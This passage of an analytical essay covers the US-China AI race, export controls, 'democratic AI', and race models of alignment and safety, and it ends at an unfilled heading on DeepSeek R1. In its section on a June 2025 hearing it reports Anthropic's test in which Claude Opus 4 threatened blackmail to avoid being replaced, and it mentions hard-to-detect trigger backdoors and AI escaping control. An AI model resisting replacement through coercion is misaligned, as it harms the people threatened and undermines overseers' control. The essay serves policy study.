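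Amodei, who runs a competitor of DeepSeek, said that the controls were not a way to avoid competition. Whatever his motives, his argument depends on China being unable to make enough good chips itself, and on a lead in AI lasting long enough to matter. In 2026 an opinion article in The Cipher Brief disputed the second point. Its author put the American lead at two or three months, down from more than a year, and argued that AI has no single threshold beyond which one country wins for good. The author gave no method for the estimate, and the lead might have been even smaller without the controls. Still, a lead of two or three months would be hard to turn into a lasting advantage unless AI improved itself very quickly.

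Despite his 2023 warning to senators, Amodei did not discuss in this essay whether the American systems would stay under human control. Yet his hope for a lasting lead depends on AI that helps build smarter AI. The Peking University scientists quoted by Wasil and Durgin expected that process to end in catastrophe by default.

### The case for selling, and control through dependence

Nvidia and David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought that the United States would gain more by spreading its technology than by restricting it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technologies with the world. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American rather than Chinese chips, software and models. He argued that letting Chinese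 AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own.

This view fits a forecast that AI far beyond human ability is not about to arrive. If such AI is imminent, keeping AI from China for a few years might decide the rivalry. But Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction" that events had proved wrong. If it is not imminent, the rivalry depends on whose products people use year after year. The White House accordingly claimed in its *AI Action Plan* that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

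Control in this argument means influence over people who depend on American suppliers. A country that has built its data centres and trained its engineers around Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to switch. The United States can then shape technical standards and attach conditions to future sales. It can also threaten to stop selling, and later do so.

But chips keep working after the seller cuts off supply, so a threat to withhold the next generation may influence a company that needs constant upgrades but will do little to a military that already has the computing power it wants. Dark Reading's *In the AI Race With China, Don't Forget About Security* describes a dilemma in which spreading American AI wins market share, but China could use the same technology for military purposes or repression. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in selling chips, as Anthropic does in DeepSeek being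 weaker.

The case for selling chips to China depends heavily on whether China would build competitive chips anyway. If it would, sales bring in money and may delay its switch to domestic chips, but they also give it computing power that it would otherwise lack for some years. If China would invest enough only under an American ban, Sacks has a stronger case for sales. Amodei thought in January 2025 that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. That favours withholding chips in the short run, but it does not settle how fast China would catch up under a ban.

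Biden's officials had also wanted other countries to depend on American technology. They had offered the middle group of countries more chips in return for security measures, which the law firm Gibson Dunn saw as a way to draw those countries towards American technology and standards. The two administrations differed more over how tightly to limit chip sales to that group, and over whether making China dependent could work too.

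### Whether denial prevents loss of control

Denying AI to China could make loss of control less likely. Fewer developers would have systems powerful enough to escape human direction, and fewer copies would run without their original safeguards. A secure lead would let American companies delay a dangerous model without being overtaken. Keeping the largest computing clusters in a few countries that watched them closely would also make it easier for governments to enforce any limit on training they might agree on.

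These benefits depend on how American companies use their lead. Export controls don't stop them from competing with one another, and Amodei expected several to have millions of chips. If they use the lead to build more powerful systems sooner, the danger from their own systems stays the same or grows.

Denial helps only if it removes more risk than the contest adds. Suppose that one American and one Chinese developer each have a 5% chance of losing control of a powerful system, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. If denial stops the Chinese developer altogether and changes nothing else, the risk falls to 5%. But if the contest also makes the American developer cut its testing, doubling its own risk to 10%, the overall risk is slightly higher than without denial. If China is only delayed and hurries to catch up, the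 risk is higher still.

The evidence that rivalry discourages caution is thin. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American promise to win a race for "global dominance" made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and it concerns the language of the race more than the chip rules. Transformer also reports that China's main AI plan mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence, and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. If that reflects Beijing's real priorities, denying China chips may be holding back a rival that was not racing towards the most dangerous systems, and might also persuade it to start.

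Selling chips does not remove the danger either. It gives more buyers more computing power, and a buyer that depends on Nvidia may still be unable to switch off its own AI. The Cipher Brief's author preferred narrow restrictions and enforceable safety agreements, modeled on Cold War arms control. Chip restrictions could help enforce such an agreement, because large clusters are hard to build without advanced chips. But an agreement to prevent loss of control would have to limit American training runs as well as Chinese ones, which the American export rules were never designed to do.

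## Alignment with democratic values

The Commerce Department partly justified its chip rules by pointing to China's use of AI to monitor its citizens. In 2024 the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI argued more broadly that democracies should lead in AI so that democratic values, rather than authoritarian ones, would shape how the world used it. People in Washington already used the phrase "democratic values", but they had mostly applied it to government policy.

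### The phrase before the companies adopted it

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) devoted a chapter of its final report to "Upholding Democratic Values". A 2018 defence bill had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it (The Washington Times, 2021). The chapter covered privacy, civil liberties and civil rights in American agencies' use of AI for national security. The commissioners wanted the United States to be a "beacon" at a time when "techno-authoritarian governance" was gaining ground abroad.

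The NSCAI also invoked democratic values in foreign policy. In the summary of *A Favorable International Technology Order*, it wrote that the United States could not counter the technological ambitions of authoritarian rivals alone. *Final Report presents the NSCAI's strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021), a reader's summary, includes a recommendation to work with allies on technologies that "strengthen democratic norms and values". Democratic values therefore limited what American agencies could do and gave the competition with China a purpose, but they did not describe what an AI model tries to do.

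Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed Gabriel's normative question of whose values to build into AI when he testified to a Senate committee in 2023. According to The New Atlantis, he proposed an "alignment data set" to give AI human values, and said that it had to come from "society as a whole, by governments as a whole". A year later, he instead divided the world into democratic and authoritarian camps.

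### Two proposals for a democratic coalition

On 25 July 2024 the *Washington Post* published an article by Altman entitled "Who will control the future of AI?" He wrote that either the United States and its allies would develop and share a global AI, or "nations or movements that don't share our values" would use AI to entrench and expand their power. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman saw "no third option".

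Axios (2024) lists the four things that Altman thought a US-led coalition needed:

- better protection of model weights and training data against theft
- many more data centres and power plants
- clear rules on AI exports and foreign investment
- an international body to set norms, perhaps like the International Atomic Energy Agency

Only the last could have dealt with whether AI systems do what people intend.

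Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, objected to Altman's use of "we" for both himself and the United States. She considered his article an attempt at securitization, which presented China as a threat to justify public support for AI companies as an exceptional measure. She also warned that Chinese leaders would hear the same message. If they believed that the loser of an AI race faced permanent subjugation, they might race harder, or try to stop the race by attacking the supply of advanced chips. Werner agreed with Altman that AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead. She made his article sound more exclusively anti-Chinese than it was by inserting "the Chinese" into a quotation where he had meant "authoritarian regimes and movements".

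That October, Amodei set out a fuller plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, since it seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, build more powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Its adversaries would become isolated until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Transformer reports that Amodei credited the idea to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government. The physicist Max Tegmark said the idea was gaining support among people in national security,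 AI safety and the technology industry.

In the entente plan, "democratic" describes the members of the coalition. Their AI has to be powerful and obey them, because a coalition that can't direct its own systems has neither military superiority nor benefits to offer. The plan therefore depends on technical alignment but does nothing to bring it about. A writer in Current Affairs criticized the plan as a "shockingly simplistic" division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and cited recent American military action as a reason to doubt that democracies are good.

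OpenAI also began to apply democratic values to its own business. On 24 October 2024, the day the White House released its national security memorandum, OpenAI (2024) published *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*. It listed "Democratic Values", which meant promoting freedom, individual rights and innovation, separately from "Safety", which meant protecting people from harm. OpenAI staff would review each proposed government use of its technology for "alignment with both our policies and our values". Here "alignment" applied to a project, such as helping an agency defend its networks, rather than to the model used in it.

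### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. It wrote that the plan could help "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). In 15 pages, OpenAI used "PRC" (People's Republic of China) 19 times, "CCP" 12 times, "China" three times and "Chinese" twice.

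OpenAI defined democratic AI by three principles. The first was a free market with fair competition. The second was freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided they follow "common-sense" technical standards for safety. The third was that governments should not use AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. The principles do not mention elections, and an AI system could meet all three and still have goals that its developers never intended.

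The contrast with China supported all five of OpenAI's requests:

- Federal law should override state AI laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the government. OpenAI argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
- Export rules should keep three tiers of countries but admit more of them to the top one. China and countries aligned with it would remain in the bottom tier.
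- American companies should be free to train models on copyrighted works. If only Chinese developers could use such data, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
- The government should help to finance and speed up the building of data centres and power lines. Otherwise investors' money would go to projects backed by the CCP.
- Federal agencies should adopt AI faster, because China had ambitious plans to use it throughout its government and military.

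If the argument about copyright is correct, American companies would be at a disadvantage, but it doesn't follow that training on copyrighted works is more democratic than asking permission. OpenAI complained about copyright rules in the European Union and proposals in Britain, and about bills in American state legislatures, all of which were the work of elected governments. In such passages, "democratic AI" comes close to meaning AI from American companies under the rules that OpenAI preferred.

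OpenAI's export proposal has a similar difficulty. It would admit a country to the top tier if the country promised to use AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens" and was unlikely to let chips leak to China. A monarchy with effective customs enforcement could meet both conditions. OpenAI also described potential customers in commercial terms, as the part of the world market that would prefer to build on American technology.

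OpenAI clearly had an interest in warning about China. According to Transformer, the *New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. That is one person's judgement of a much earlier claim, and OpenAI's warnings could be true even if the company profited from them.

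*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that giving up oversight to gain a few months' lead makes no sense, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months. OpenAI had also written that the American lead was narrowing, but took this as a reason to hurry. Whether giving up oversight is worthwhile depends, like Amodei's case for export controls, on whether the leader can make a short lead last.

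The phrase remained unclear when OpenAI took it abroad. In a document on the security of its programme for foreign governments, OpenAI described the aim as a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". The Christian Science Monitor (2025) found the meaning of "democratic AI" elusive. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) placed more weight on democratic accountability and human judgement when governments use AI. In the principles behind that statement, OpenAI acknowledged that it "is not elected" and offered to help oversight bodies understand how public agencies use AI. This emphasis is closer to the NSCAI's chapter on American agencies than to the contest with China.

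### What changed in the meaning of "aligned"

In Christiano's sense, an AI system is aligned with its operator, so it may no longer be aligned if someone else becomes the operator. The political sense refers instead to alignment with the principles of a form of government, which stay the same whoever is in charge.

The thing described as aligned varies a good deal. In the 2024 memorandum it was the government's innovation, and in OpenAI's statement of the same day it was a proposed use of AI. In the 2025 submission, OpenAI wanted as much of the world as possible to be "aligned to democratic values". It also used "aligned" for countries on China's side and for research labs that suit local industries, but never for the goals of a model. So OpenAI did not claim that a model from a democracy must be technically aligned, but a reader who sees "democratic" and "aligned" together so often could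 easily draw that conclusion.

The two senses also require different evidence. To check technical alignment, researchers have to find out whether a system keeps trying to do what its operators want, even when it could do otherwise unnoticed. To check whether AI is democratic, they would look at who owns the developer, which laws bind it, how it lets governments use its models, and perhaps what the models say about politics. A good result on one check is not evidence of a good result on the other. The technical sense remains in use alongside the newer one, and Amodei still used "misalignment" that way in 2026.

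### Does the developer's government matter?

Alignment with democratic values matters because somebody has to decide what a model will say about history, religion and the government. A company that follows the Chinese guidance Wasil and Durgin found on "core Socialist values" will train its models to reflect those values. American politicians also want influence over models' values, as Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" showed. Better technical alignment makes censorship more reliable if a developer wants its model to avoid a forbidden subject.

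The argument is stronger still for systems that act as well as talk. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei pointed out that autocrats now need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse, whereas AI systems might not. He feared that a powerful AI system could read a whole population's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. The people on that list would be in danger because the system reliably does what its operator wants, and a fault that made it disobey might save them.

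But a model developed in a democracy can still pursue goals that nobody chose. Electing different people to give the orders does not affect whether the system follows them. Amodei described training as closer to "growing" a system than "building" it, and listed deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours researchers had already seen. He rejected the view that AI will inevitably seek power, but considered misalignment a real risk, separate from the risk that a government or company would misuse an obedient system.

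Democracy may indirectly make AI safer, because a free press can expose dangerous failures and legislators can require tests, but only if people use those powers. In its submission, OpenAI asked for protection from state rules on frontier models, citing California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release.

### Four combinations

Combining the two distinctions gives four cases. "Aligned" in this table means technically aligned with the developer.

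| System and developer | Main danger | Policy that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, democratic country | Officials or company leaders use an obedient system to spy on citizens or seize power | Legal limits on agencies, scrutiny of AI companies, and rules that stop a few people from acting alone |
| Aligned, authoritarian country | Rulers use it to repress their own people or dominate other countries | Export controls, security for model weights, military and cyber defence, and international norms against the worst uses |
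| Misaligned, democratic country | The system pursues goals nobody chose, and people cannot stop it | Alignment research, tests before release, tools for oversight and shutdown, and authority to delay a release |
| Misaligned, authoritarian country | The same loss of control, in a place where outsiders may find it harder to inspect or intervene | Export controls if they stop the project, and otherwise shared safety methods and verified limits on both sides |

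The first case can look like success, but a system that obeys whoever holds office will keep obeying if an elected leader stops respecting the law. Amodei ranked democracies second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors that might abuse AI to seize power, and listed companies such as his own further down. He thought the US government could probably record every conversation in public places lawfully, and that AI could use the recordings to work out most citizens' loyalties. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

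Policies that address the risk of an authoritarian country having an aligned system can make a democracy more likely to build a misaligned one. This would happen if the entente's members cut their testing to stay ahead. If the entente is ahead, it will also probably be the first to build a system powerful enough to escape control.

The hardest choice concerns a misaligned system in an authoritarian country. American researchers could share methods for keeping AI under control, but if the methods worked, they would turn a system that nobody controls into one that an autocrat does. Suppose that the developer will deploy the system whatever anyone else does. With probability p the system escapes control and causes harm L. Otherwise it obeys, and its rulers use it to cause harm T. The expected harm is

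pL + (1 − p)T.

If a shared method lowers p by d, the expected harm falls by d(L − T). Sharing therefore helps whenever loss of control (L) would be worse than what the rulers would do with an obedient system (T), however likely loss of control was to begin with. People who mainly fear human extinction will tend to favour sharing, while those who think a permanent global dictatorship would be about as bad will see little benefit in it. This assumes that the developer would deploy the system even without the method. If the method gave the developer the confidence to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, sharing could increase the harm even where loss of control is the worse outcome.

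## Alignment as a condition for winning the race to superintelligence

From 2024, several American writers and witnesses argued that the United States had to solve alignment in order to beat China. They reasoned that a coalition of democracies would gain nothing by building the most powerful AI first if it could not control it. They used "alignment" in its technical sense, but added winning the race to the existing reason for wanting it, which was that a misaligned system would endanger everyone.

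### Aschenbrenner's four premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published a 165-page series of essays and launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argued from four premises:

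1. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, is close. AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. It would then take over AI research and produce superintelligence about a year later.
2. The first country to have superintelligence gains a decisive military and economic advantage, because it can speed up every branch of science and technology. China could still get there first.
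3. Nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI much smarter than people. The problem is solvable, but a mistake while AI is improving very fast could be catastrophic.
4. A country with a comfortable lead can spend part of it on alignment. A country that is barely ahead cannot afford to slow down.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States had to stay well ahead and guard its discoveries. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a reader's outline, he thought theft would make American safety work mostly irrelevant because whoever stole an AGI's weights could ignore it. In extracts published in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He expected superintelligence to become America's most important defence project.

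The answers to the four questions from the start show that "alignment" changed little as a word, although its setting changed a lot. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the "free world" from both China and a system that nobody controls, and he thought the government would have to do much of this work. Success meant that a free country reached superintelligence first, with a system that obeyed it.

As with export controls, a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, and the promise of lasting dominance is a strong reason to press on instead. The lead may also be short. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. Mahmood (2026), testifying to a House committee, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. If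 AI takes a year to go from human level to superintelligence, seven months is a good deal of extra time, but nobody knows whether solving alignment takes seven months or twenty years.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024, the first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, but the commission left out alignment. All 12 members voted for the report.

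The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. That system rests on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used a year earlier to make companies report safety tests.

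The recommendation does not mention alignment, safety or human control. It is only a few lines long, and its drafters may have meant to leave such questions to whoever ran the programme. Still, "acquiring" AGI suggests that it would belong to whoever built it, as an atomic bomb does. The scientists at Los Alamos never had to ask whether the bomb would obey them, because it had no goals.

Some writers on defence still addressed the problem. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, called on the "Free World" both to win the AGI race and to avert the existential risks that any winner would still face.

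### The hearing of June 2025

At a hearing on 25 June 2025, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned three witnesses about AI. The chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke of "a new Cold War". The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped human control. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe, and announced a bill to require AGI to be "aligned with human values". He also claimed that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI".

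Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came nearest to Aschenbrenner's position. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement", because "we have to get safety right". He distinguished misuse from accidents, and illustrated the risk of accidents with a test of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers had it act as an assistant at an invented company and let it read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and artificial, and that models from every major AI company behaved similarly when tested.

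From this Clark concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". When Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry, Clark said no, because American companies do this research, increasingly with government partners, and publish it. If a Chinese model behaved the same way, Americans might never hear about it. This is a good reason to think that Americans will learn of such faults sooner in their own models, but it doesn't show that they can fix them. Clark added that hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word is very hard to find, and that an Anthropic team would need about a month to check one outside model for it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

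Representative Nathaniel Moran then asked how the United States could use AI to do AI research while stopping China from doing the same. Clark answered that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it very occasionally tries blackmail, so developers must work on safety "or else, you will lose the race".

It was harder to say whether alignment also slows AI development. Representative Dusty Johnson suggested that safety and speed conflict. Clark disagreed, saying that airbags and seat belts had enlarged the market for cars and that he had so far seen no trade-off in AI. But when Representative Ro Khanna later asked about compulsory outside checks on high-risk uses, Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", and thought it too early to decide. Both answers can be true, but the market will supply only the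 safety work that buyers reward, so Congress has to consider the rest.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, distinguished two races. He said the United States was competing with China for commercial and military advantage and should win, but the race to superintelligence was "humanity against time". In his written statement, he said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that a treaty might be necessary (Beall, 2025). He proposed to the House Select Committee on the CCP a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China and a way to verify any limits. He thinks the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors.

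In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall warned that confusing the commercial race with the race to superintelligence "invites catastrophe". But the two are hard to separate because the same chips and companies serve both. His advice on the commercial race, which included "deregulation and acceleration", would probably speed up the development of superintelligence. Representative Eli Crane raised this difficulty at a later meeting that Beall attended, asking whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" by running the race, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*.

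The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, heads a defence research institute, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) did not mention misalignment. He thought the United States could fail by letting China steal its innovations, or by taking "counsel of our fears" and slowing down. When Johnson asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down, he answered "Absolutely". He suspected, wrongly, that China was having no similar conversation about the risks. Wasil and Durgin had already collected warnings from Chinese scientists and from a standards committee.

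Mahnken worried that Chinese commanders would trust AI too much. He said the Chinese military treats war as a science with correct answers, and might accept an AI's answer as the correct one. That could be a way for China "to not win a war but get into a war". This danger comes from human judgement, so it could arise even with a perfectly aligned system.

At a congressional hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether any country's failure might create an independent AI that everyone would have to deal with. Of the questions asked, hers fit least well into a contest between nations. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the researcher Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

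### Alignment research as a national advantage

Judd Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, went further than Clark. In "AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control", a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, he argued that alignment makes AI more capable as well as safer. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers interested in alignment had developed the method, and it turned models that only continued a text into assistants that companies could sell. Rosenblatt concluded that the country that learns to keep AI aligned will have the more useful AI, and that Washington should invest in alignment. He also pointed out that Beijing connects controllable AI with national power.

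The example is real and gives people who care only about beating China a reason to pay for alignment research, but it has limits. Training on human feedback improves the behaviour that people see and rate. Claude Opus 4 had been trained this way and still attempted blackmail in Anthropic's test. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but they cannot easily tell whether it would keep following them when nobody was checking. Competition may therefore produce plenty of the alignment work that is profitable and too little of the work that prevents loss of control.

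The method did not remain an American advantage either. Christiano, whose definition of alignment opened this history, published it with other researchers, so Chinese companies could use it too. To preserve the next such discovery as an American advantage, the US government would have to keep it secret, which would leave Chinese developers with less reliable systems.

### A model of the race

The dispute between Johnson and Clark over speed had a precise form long before either spoke. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

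c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose that the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.6, and that the rival takes no precautions, so its score is 0.6. To beat it, the leader must keep its safety level just under 0.3, which means a disaster risk of just over 70%. If the gap is only 0.1, the leader's safety level can be no higher than 0.1, and the risk is at least 90%. This arithmetic illustrates Aschenbrenner's fourth premise, that a bigger lead allows more safety.

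But the rival need not be so reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a level of enmity, e. A team values its own successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, so losing the race is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and the team does not mind who wins when e is 0.

Write Δ for the gap in capability, and suppose that both sides know it. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival stops trying to overtake when the two are equal, which happens when

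s = Δ/e,

or at complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is again 0.3. Halve the enmity and it rises to 0.6, because the rival now does better to accept second place than to win with an AI that would probably fail. Halving the hostility helps exactly as much as doubling the lead.

The two remedies can also cancel each other. If a government doubles its lead from 0.1 to 0.2, but the other side's resentment of its measures raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.2. Export controls could have this effect, although the model gives no way to measure how much hostility they cause.

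The risk also depends on what teams know. Armstrong and colleagues calculated it for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The figures below come from their formulas, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
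| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The pattern in these figures is more useful than the values, which are not forecasts because nobody can measure capability or enmity on such scales. Less enmity lowers the risk in every column, and risk is lowest when capabilities are unknown, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Clark asked Congress to pay for better intelligence on Chinese AI. In the model, such intelligence would make a leader safer if it revealed a wide gap and more reckless if it revealed a narrow one.

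The model's results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that safety work always slows a team down, which Rosenblatt denied outright and Clark denied for the present. If some alignment work adds more to a team's capability than the team loses by doing it, every team will do that work, and competition will push teams to skip only the safety work that brings no such gain. The second assumption is that any team can make its system completely safe if it gives up enough speed. The model is too optimistic here, because if alignment is still unsolved, a team can give up all its speed and still build something it cannot control.

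### Sabotage, and the Manhattan trap

In the model, a team that falls behind can only cut its precautions or lose, but a state can also sabotage its rival. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that states would do so. If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would expect either to fall under its power or to suffer with everyone else when it lost control of the AI. Both outcomes would threaten their survival, so they would sabotage the project first, by hacking it or, at worst, by bombing its data centres. The paper called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and predicted that the threat of sabotage would deter any country from seeking sole possession of superintelligence. It opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence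 because rivals would notice it and respond.

Their argument undermines the hope that the leading country could use its lead to solve alignment, since its rivals would not wait while it did so. Deterrence would have to provide the time instead, by making everyone afraid to rush ahead. Unlike the other arguments, this one treats an American loss of control as China's problem too, and so as something China might act to prevent.

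This kind of deterrence depends on a rival knowing how far a project has progressed, which may be hard to see when much of the progress is better software inside a guarded building. A rival that mistakes an ordinary training run for the final stage of building superintelligence may start a needless war. Aschenbrenner's locked-down laboratories would protect against theft but make that mistake more likely. Mahnken also expected data centres to become targets, but he presented this as a danger to guard against. If the United States guarded them well enough, the threat of sabotage would no longer restrain it.

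Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman drew a different conclusion from similar premises in *The Manhattan Trap*, published soon after the Commission's recommendation. They granted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. They argued that these assumptions, which motivate a race, also make it dangerous, because racing raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control, and the end of liberal democracy in the winning country, where a few people would hold overwhelming power.

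They described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint to winning but will race if it doubts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, a race between both is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 3, because the winner may lose control of what it builds, restraint is the better choice for a country that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back. If racing alone is worth 5, racing is the better choice however much a country trusts the other.

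The argument depends on how dangerous winning would be, and progress on alignment would reduce that danger. A method that made superintelligence reliably obedient would raise the value of winning alone, perhaps from 3 to 5, and remove a selfish reason for restraint. Solving alignment could therefore make it harder to get the two countries to hold back, though it would still prevent a catastrophe if they raced anyway.

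Supporters of a race can reply that the rivals do not trust each other. A country that stops while its rival secretly continues gets the worst result, and improvements in software are harder to count than large data centres. Katzke and Futerman thought that states could cooperate. Beall would talk only if someone found adequate means of verification. In September 2026, Amodei called for coordination on the pace of development while still preferring an American lead.

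### Whether China is running the race

All of this assumes that both countries are racing to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, questioned that assumption in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He accepted that the two countries compete in AI, but doubted that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. He found little public evidence for this, saw a Chinese emphasis on using AI across the economy, and warned that American talk of a race could bring one about. According to Transformer, China's main AI plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, which fits his view.

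The June hearing produced little evidence for the other side. Krishnamoorthi gave no source for China's "all-out push". Beall recalled that Xi Jinping gave a New Year's speech in 2018 with *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind him. This suggests that Xi's staff wanted him to look interested in AI seven years before the hearing. Mahnken's description of China as a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions even supports the doubters, because a follower's pace depends on the leader's.

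China's published plans cannot rule out a state race to superintelligence, because they would not mention a secret programme. DeepSeek's founder has openly made AGI his company's goal, and Beijing could adopt that goal once it looked achievable. China might also reach superintelligence unintentionally, by building ever better systems for its factories and armed forces. These possibilities do not show that a state race was under way in 2025, but even if none was, one could still begin by 2027.

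A leader can do harm by either underestimating or overestimating its gap over a rival, and the race model gives a rough idea of how much. Under full enmity, if the true gap is 0.3 but the leader believes it is only 0.1, the leader will keep its safety at 0.1 and run a 90% risk of disaster when it could have won with a 70% risk. If the true gap is 0.1 but the leader believes it is 0.3, it will keep its safety near 0.3, and the rival can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese victory will prefer to underestimate the gap, while someone who mainly fears losing control of AI will prefer to overestimate it, since the risk of disaster is then nearer 80% than 90% even if the rival overtakes.

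## DeepSeek R1 and risk judged by a model's country of origin

American politicians often judged the gap with China by the latest Chinese model. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed them most. DeepSeek released it with its weights on 20 January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone copy, modify and sell it. Over the next two years, Congress and the Commerce Department came to treat R1 and other Chinese models as risky partly because they were Chinese. This is adversary-origin risk, the risk that people attribute to a model because of its country of origin.

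### R1 and its reception

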